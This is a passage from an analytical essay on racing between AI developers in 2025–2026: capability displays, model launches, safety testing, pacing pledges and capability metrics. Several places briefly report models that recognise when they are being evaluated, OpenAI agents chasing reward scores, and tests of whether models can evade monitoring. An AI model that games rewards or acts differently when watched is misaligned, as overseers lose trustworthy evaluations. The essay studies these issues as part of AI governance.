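OpenAI's announcement fails the first test because Google had not yet published anything. A company can also rush to announce before a rival it expects to announce soon, but OpenAI describes its timing differently. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said that an olympiad board member had asked the company to wait until after the award ceremony, and Willison quotes him as saying it "happily honored" the request. In another statement, reproduced in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, Brown said that the organizers had invited OpenAI about two months earlier to compete using Lean, and that OpenAI had declined because it was working on reasoning in ordinary language.

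OpenAI's display was quicker than Google's but less informative. OpenAI stayed outside the official process, so it could publish first, but three former medallists marked its answers instead of the official graders. The mathematician Terence Tao warned at the time against comparing results when the companies choose their own test conditions. A team will look better if it can submit the best of many attempts or quietly withdraw when it fails.

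The two announcements can't have made either system more capable, because both companies already had their solutions. But the reward for display may have influenced the research much earlier. In *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, published by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, an investor at the firm recalled that Altman's slides included an olympiad gold medal when he pitched to them in 2021. OpenAI was evidently using the goal to impress investors four years before it had a result to show, and it would have had that incentive even without a rival.

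### The mathematical results of 2026

Eisenstadt and Metz noted in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* that OpenAI and Anthropic have been trying for years to demonstrate their best AI models on hard problems in mathematics and the life sciences. In 2026 the companies turned to famous problems.

| Date | Result | AI used |
|---|---|---|
| May | Disproof of Erdős's 1946 conjecture on how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart | Internal OpenAI model |
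| By July | Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra, in three or more dimensions | Anthropic's Fable |
| September | Solution of the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids | OpenAI models |
| November 20 | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Anthropic's Claude |
| December 2 | Proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory | Internal version of Google's Gemini 4 |

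The Decoder reported the May result, Tao wrote about the July one in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), and Radar Digital reported the December one.

OpenAI's work in September is the most likely to have been a response, because its push on famous problems began a day after Alpöge's cryptic post. On November 20, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem than OpenAI's, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. If displays escalate, we would expect a rival to improve on the same result, as happened here two months later. But mathematicians also improve on each other's results when no company is involved, and the dates don't show when Alpöge and Buckmaster started.

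The Riemann proof came out the same day. By Alpöge's account, Anthropic's share sale and his own impatience determined the date. He asked the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether he could announce the proof, because the sale was approaching. He published the day after the sale, as Associated Press reported, and wrote that he "just could not live if I waited even longer". At that point he had no readable paper, because an early draft had grown to more than 250,000 pages, and he conceded that he had not yet mastered much of the surrounding mathematics.

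The clearest response to the Riemann proof came from outside the AI industry. Hours later, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a separate proof attempt by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had worked without AI. Masullo had shown colleagues his manuscript months earlier but hadn't finished writing it. According to TechRadar's *Claude may have solved a $1 million math problem*, Alpöge's announcement apparently brought forward the checking of Masullo's work, and readers using AI soon found possible errors. thezvi adds in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Masullo considered the manuscript far from ready. Vakil's announcement passes all three tests because it followed a rival's, came early and sacrificed completeness. There were no customers or shareholders to impress, so credit for being first seems to have been enough of a reward.

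The 12-day gap between the Riemann proof and Google's result of December 2 is weak evidence that Google was responding to the proof. The four gaps between the five dates in the table average about seven weeks. If results arrived at random at that rate, there would be about a 60% chance of at least one gap of 12 days or less. Google DeepMind's agents might have done the work within the 12 days, or the company might have had it ready for a month.

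The displays grew in 2026, and they required real capability. The AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom thezvi quotes, noted that a week before Alpöge's announcement, forecasters still expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2035. Their surprise is evidence that AI improved faster than they had thought, but not that rivalry between developers caused the improvement.

### September 22, 2026

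Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna about an hour later, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic And OpenAI Launch New AI Models With Lower Prices, Increased Power* (2026). The heads of both companies had called for slower development days earlier. In *What AI slowdown?*, Nolan (2026) described the timing as a sign of heated rivalry.

OpenAI could have known about Anthropic's launch well before that hour. The day before, 新智元's *Opus 5.5跨级偷袭！直扑GPT-6* (2026) reported leaks that Opus 5.5 might appear that Tuesday at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Both the day and the prices were right. But the same article said programmers had already found Sol in OpenAI's systems, so OpenAI was already well into preparing its own launch.

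The type of product isn't surprising either, since OpenAI often follows an expensive flagship with cheaper versions, as Nolan points out. It had launched its flagship GPT-6 Astra earlier that month. Sol cost $2 for input and $10 for output, which was half the price of Opus 5.5 but also half the price of Sol's predecessor, so the price need not have been meant to undercut Anthropic. OpenAI may have picked the hour to take attention away from Anthropic, which would have required no sacrifice, but there is no sign that it brought forward the launch or enlarged it.

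The two companies had also launched AI models on the same day in February, according to Mint's *OpenAI launches GPT‑5.3-Codex as AI race heats up*. If each developer launches every 35 days and only on weekdays, any given pair has about a 7% chance of sharing a launch day at least twice in a year. But five developers form ten pairs, so the chance that at least one pair will do so is about 50%.

The companies did compete on price. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the financial technology company Ramp, told Nolan that they were in a price war that reduced their ability to profit from AI. Both companies said they were passing on savings from greater efficiency, so it is unclear how much profit they gave up. The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI release cheaper AI even as safety fears grow* also mentions pressure from low-cost competitors, particularly Chinese ones. That pressure could have led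 both companies to launch cheaper models in the same month even if neither had been watching the other. A price war may also slow capability research by leaving developers less money for it, unless investors make up the difference.

### Shorter safety testing

Several insiders have said that OpenAI neglected safety to launch sooner. Jan Leike, its former head of alignment, left in 2024 and said that safety had taken second place to "shiny products", according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. Leike had firsthand knowledge, but he had also been in dispute with the company's leaders, and his criticism was of its priorities in general.

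In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had once allowed months for safety tests but now gave testers only days, as summarized in Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). At least one of them was still testing OpenAI's models and called the change reckless, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, so the criticism did not come only from former employees who might hold a grudge.

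The report's comparison with GPT-4, which had six months of testing before its release in 2023, is less fair than it looks. A company that launched something every 35 days and tested each model for six months would have about five models in testing at any time, many of them small improvements on the last, so some shortening was to be expected. But the sources said that testing had also become less thorough and had fewer resources, so larger teams doing the same work faster would not explain the change.

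OpenAI did not rebut the report in detail. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about it, a spokesperson pointed to the company's newly revised safety framework. Under that revision, OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, according to *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). The revision is a documented company decision, unlike the shortened tests, but it does not show how long OpenAI tested for the risks it still counted as critical.

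In 2026, safety concerns delayed some launches. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely only after additional testing and held back another model in September. OpenAI and Anthropic briefly paused work on new systems after the break-ins that came to light in July. Anthropic said Opus 5.5 had been through its most rigorous alignment testing so far and had also been evaluated by outside groups.

These delays are weak evidence that the companies would have been as careful on their own, because the government asked for the limited release of GPT-5.6 and the pauses followed serious accidents. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, said that neither company had acted responsibly even after those accidents. More testing may also be less useful than it used to be. Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 5.5 often suspects it is being evaluated, which makes its behaviour in real use harder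 to predict. We also can't tell whether testing times have kept getting shorter, as reported in 2025, or have lengthened again, because we don't have figures for how long testers had before each launch in 2026.

### Which claims the cases support

| Case | Displays escalate | Capability advances faster | Safety work suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard, 2022–2023 | Yes | Probably, through Google's reorganized research | Yes, through lower standards for launches |
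| Olympiad, 2025 | They came sooner but were no larger | No evidence | No evidence |
| Mathematical results, 2026 | Yes, with rivalry a likely cause in September | Progress was fast, but the cause is unknown | No evidence |
| Launches of September 22, 2026 | Weak evidence, mainly of competition on price | No evidence | No evidence |

The reports of shortened testing at OpenAI support the third claim more directly than any other case except Bard. They come from people who knew the work, but they don't establish that a rival's display led OpenAI to shorten the testing.

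Bard is the strongest case and also the oldest. Google was then a large company with a cautious launch policy and much to lose, so it had more room to speed up than a developer that already launches something every few weeks. The sample is also biased, because journalists write about launches that seem to respond to a rival's and rarely about a rival's launch that a company ignored. A fairer test would start from a complete list of launches and compare each launch date with the one the company had set before its rivals acted, but only the companies have those earlier dates.

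## Restraint and concealment as competitive moves

A developer can also compete by holding back. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says he asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. But thezvi points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that recruits who want to fit in may praise the practice whether or not they care about it. Displays of restraint, like displays of capability, can't easily be checked by their audience.

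### Making restraint believable

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes four kinds of cost that can make a promise credible. They differ in when the party making the promise incurs them and in whether its later conduct changes how large they are.

| Type | When the developer pays | Does later conduct matter? | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
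| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | Yes | A public promise to let outsiders test its AI models |
| Sunk costs | At once | No | Building large test facilities |
| Instalment costs | Over time | No | Sales lost while holding back a finished product |
| Reducible costs | At once, with a chance of recovering some of it | Yes | Research that makes AI models easier to interpret |

The first Claude is a loose example of instalment costs. Anthropic completed it in 2022 and released it in 2023, according to TianPan.co's *Measuring Agent Capabilities and Anthropic’s RSP* (2025). By then ChatGPT was already on the market, and Anthropic could not recover the sales or attention it had missed. The example is loose because a company can stop incurring such costs at any time by releasing the product. According to the online post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, Anthropic also gave people the impression around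 2022 that its launches would not advance the frontier, but it never made a firm public commitment. By 2026 it was launching some of the most capable AI models in the world.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies the four types to a harder case, in which the United States tries to convince its adversaries that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Two of the difficulties it describes also apply to companies: the gain from breaking a promise may grow enormously once AI gives one side a decisive lead, and the people who made the promise may leave or change their minds.

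They also argue that sunk costs are a poor signal of restraint. Suppose Aster promises to slow down if Birch does, and Birch's slowdown is worth 3 to Aster. A careful Aster would keep the promise. A careless one would race on in secret and gain another 10. If Aster spends 2 on a test facility to prove its good faith, a careful Aster comes out 1 ahead and a careless one 11 ahead. Either would build the facility, so Birch learns nothing from it. In Spence's job market, strong applicants could send the signal more easily than weak ones, whereas here the dishonest sender has more to gain from being believed.

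A deposit works better. If Aster places 12 with a third party and loses it if it races, a careless Aster gets 3 by keeping its word and 1 by breaking it, so Birch doesn't need to know which kind of company Aster is. This assumes that cheating is always detected. With a 50% chance of detection, the deposit would have to exceed 20, and if a breakthrough also raised the gain from cheating to 100, it would have to exceed 200. Patell and Guest consider such reducible costs among the more promising signals, but this kind of escrow has little precedent.

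### Claude Mythos Preview

In its best-known act of restraint, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026, citing a leap in hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organizations so that they could secure their software. Axios reported that the model had found flaws that nobody had noticed for nearly two decades. Because attackers and defenders can use the same tool, giving defenders a head start makes sense if the ability is real.

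In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It could not tell how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice. Still, the jump in exploitation alone gives some reason for caution, because attackers can do a lot of damage with known flaws that have not yet been repaired.

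Anthropic probably lost some of its lead by delaying Mythos. In October Amodei wrote that the company had held the model back from February to June and had likely given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. The estimate is the company's own, made months later and shortly before it sold shares. On June 9 Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

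A company also displays capability when it announces that it is withholding a system. Customers, investors and officials all learned that Anthropic had something too powerful to sell, and almost none of them could test it. The newsletter Tech Trenches says it has heard similar claims since 2019, when OpenAI at first withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) similarly complains that Amodei's later calls for a slowdown came from the company that was winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

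Epoch AI's finding is evidence against the charge that Anthropic invented the danger, but the company may still have profited from announcing it. If delaying a release costs a developer 4 units of revenue and the publicity from announcing the danger brings in 5, the developer would do both even if it cared nothing for safety. Nobody has measured either figure for Mythos. Silence would not clearly have been better, because a public warning also alerts everyone outside the chosen group that they need to repair their systems quickly.

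Rivals felt the effects partly through the government's new role as gatekeeper. An executive order in June encouraged developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access before a release. Earlier drafts set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Also in June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a few partners at the government's request. A developer that has already delayed its own release loses little when its competitors have to wait too, so a sincere warning can also help it compete.

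### What the promises bind anyone to do

Between June and November 2026, the industry issued several statements about slowing down. They commit their signatories to less than the headlines implied.

| Date | Statement | What it obliges anyone to do | Limit on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic's pledge to slow down | Slow down if every rival does | Only if the condition is met |
| July | "Pacing the Frontier" petition | Nothing | None |
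| September 12 | Amodei's first essay | Anthropic admits outside evaluators | None |
| September 29 | White House accord | Six companies set up controls and audits, with no penalty for failing to | None |
| November 30 | Amodei's second essay | Nothing enforceable, but Anthropic reports a delay and a trial waiting period | Set by Anthropic itself |

Tech Trenches dismissed the June pledge as one that "never has to be kept", because some rival would always refuse to join. The arithmetic supports part of this complaint. If each of four American rivals independently had a 90% chance of joining, there would be a 66% chance that all four joined. Adding ten Chinese developers with the same odds would lower the chance of everyone joining to 23%.

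OpenAI's revised 2025 safety framework allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The least careful developer could therefore lower the standard for the rest. If each of 14 rivals had an independent 10% chance of releasing such a system, there would be a 77% chance that at least one would do so.

Making a slowdown conditional on rivals' behavior can still be useful, because a developer that slows down regardless of what they do can be exploited. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, starting Safe and then copying the other player was the only simple strategy that held up at the highest risk. A condition is more useful if it names a few close competitors and specifies something that can be checked.

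The July petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools for slowing down if that ever becomes necessary. The signatories don't say that a slowdown is already necessary or promise to do anything themselves. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic signed, and both companies endorsed the text, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. OpenAI had helped to word it. The petition requires so little of its signers that it is weak evidence of what they would give up, but it makes it easier for each company to believe that the others would consider a deal.

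By September, some developers wanted more restraint. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), state lawmakers behind three AI safety laws called on the developers to agree on a pacing framework immediately.

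Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) followed on September 12. It proposes that developers give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself only to the first proposal. Amodei noted that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support. Competition law is an obvious obstacle, since competitors that agree to release better products more slowly can look like a cartel.

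Sam Altman also promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward", and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down*. Ten days after the essay, Anthropic and OpenAI launched new models within about an hour of each other. The launches didn't contradict either company's promise, which covered only access for evaluators.

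Even this promise has proved hard to keep in full. thezvi reports that evaluators are getting useful access, but less than an employee would have, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

On September 29, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Each company agreed to monitor its models with internal controls, have a team and then an outsider check those controls, and have a committee of independent directors oversee the results. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. IANS' *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* reported that he also said at the event that "whoever wins super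 intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place, which would give any signatory that believed him a strong reason to hurry.

Gan applies his model of three racing developers to the accord and concludes that it would not slow them, because each would still gain as much from speed as before. Audits might push the developers to do more safety work, so he also calculates that effect. In his starting case, each developer uses 5% of its computing power for safety and 50% for capability research, and the risk of catastrophe is 75%. If all three had to use 25% for safety, they would raise capability research to 75%, and the risk would fall only to 54%. Adding a common rule on speed would lower the risk to 4%.

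The real increase in research would probably be smaller than in Gan's model. A developer that uses 25% of its computing power for safety and 75% for research has none left for customers. Gan's developers accept this because they earn nothing from customers during the race, but real developers could hardly do so. An audit might also lead a company to postpone a training run, which Gan assumes can't happen. But Gan is right that the accord doesn't require any company to postpone anything.

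His starting figure for safety is about 9% of the computing power used for research and development. That isn't unreasonably low, since Anthropic reported that safety work took 6% of its own in one week of July, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026).

Amodei's second essay, published on November 30, goes further by reporting something Anthropic had given up. The company postponed the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Anthropic also transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* (2026). UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reported that smaller research projects continued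 and would make up for part of the delay.

Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model in research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Such waits would slow progress only modestly, since the older model would still be at work. If the new model made research 20% faster, a 14-day wait would set the company back about 2.3 days, and a 90-day wait would set it back 15. The wait is more useful for giving people time to examine the new model before it helps build the next one.

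Outsiders can't confirm much of this. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The newsletter accepts that the schedule changed, since Anthropic also reported the delay in its prospectus, but it is less convinced that the delay was much of a sacrifice, because Anthropic kept launching products during it.

Investors did not treat the delay as a serious loss either. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, though index funds had to buy the stock that day for an unrelated reason. Although the essay was about slowing down, it worked as a display of capability. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell after it mentioned that Claude was helping Anthropic replace outside software with its own, Mynavi News reported.

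Some critics think any slowdown is too little. Representative Greg Casar wants a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s Not Enough*. Amodei opposes a pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build such systems first.

### Reasons to keep a capability quiet

A developer that releases an AI model lets its competitors learn from it. In distillation, they train their own model to imitate a stronger model's answers. US security agencies accused six Chinese companies in September 2026 of doing this to American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The technique is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters quoted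 a US official who saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Distillation gives developers a reason to display a capability without releasing it. Rivals can't train on a model's outputs if they have no way to query it, but investors and recruits can still admire what it does. Anthropic got both advantages with the Riemann proof, and with Mythos in April. This approach works less well with customers, because they pay for what they can use.

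Governments also give developers a reason to conceal capabilities. After Mythos, every developer knew that announcing a dangerous ability could attract government scrutiny. A developer can avoid rules that apply only to released products by keeping a model for internal use, and rules that apply above some level of capability give it a reason to understate what it has built. Amodei's proposed law would close the first gap by requiring risk assessments before training and internal use as well as before release.

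Companies keep some systems internal because they aren't ready, as OpenAI did with a model in September. Anthropic is keeping some newer models from general release until it has better filters against misuse, according to Tech Trenches. Outsiders can't distinguish such a decision from an attempt to hide an advantage.

Fewer displays would therefore be poor evidence of less racing. The research group METR had extensive access to Anthropic between August and October 2026 and estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the change. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue for a single jump at Mythos and no lasting acceleration.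 Adding the unreleased models made that argument untenable.

An unreleased model can even speed up the race if its developer uses it for research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of this research AI does, and Infobae reports that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development since August. Secrecy also helps anyone who wants to cheat on an agreement, as Fudenberg and Koh showed.

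Restraint may also slow a race. If displays raise money, a developer that stops making them may have less to spend on its next model. Rivals with no displays to respond to may also feel less urgency. Neither effect is visible in the METR figures, but those come from one company in a year when it made many displays.

### Measuring capability for pacing

An agreement to slow down needs a measure that covers unreleased systems. In November, Pachocki proposed pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss. Developers would agree on limits and not go below each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. OpenAI published its own figures, although Pachocki acknowledged that they gave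 competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and published Anthropic's curve. He considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it does not account for reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. The figures below, reported in ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, show how much loss leaves out.

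| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher.

Kaplan also warns that developers could manipulate the loss once it became a target, and that a limit on pretraining alone would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Badly designed rewards in reinforcement learning can teach a model to chase scores, as OpenAI's agents did in July. In automated tests of Anthropic's recent models, those with more pretraining showed slightly less misaligned behaviour. Misalignment scores fell from 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan treats this trend with caution because models increasingly recognize when they are being tested.

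The capability score in the table is Anthropic's version of an index by Epoch AI that puts AI models and benchmarks on one scale, as *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains. In a simple version of the method, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

where a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. With a at 0.1 and a difficulty of 140, a model with an ability of 130 would score 27% and one with an ability of 150 would score 73%. Since the difficulties are estimated too, two models can be compared even if they took different tests. The index covers both stages of training, but it inherits the weaknesses of its benchmarks, including benchmark-specific tuning.

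A limit on such a score would give developers a reason to show inspectors low scores, whereas now they want high ones to impress customers. A company selling a model couldn't easily advertise its capabilities to customers while hiding them from inspectors, so its advertising would help enforce the limit. This check wouldn't work for an unreleased model, which has no advertising to contradict a low score.

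Computing power is not a simple substitute. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, argues that this is bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips, because smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to train dangerous systems. A reply notes that the largest models, such as Mythos, may well have used more.

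Kaplan would therefore have developers test finished models on broad capability indexes, test directly whether a model can evade monitoring, and track how much AI speeds up their research. Outside auditors would also work inside the companies, and developers would have to wait before using a new frontier model to help build its successor.

METR could state its conclusions about Anthropic freely, but the company removed much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out information that could help other developers, according to a German repost of the report, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. METR warned that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal.
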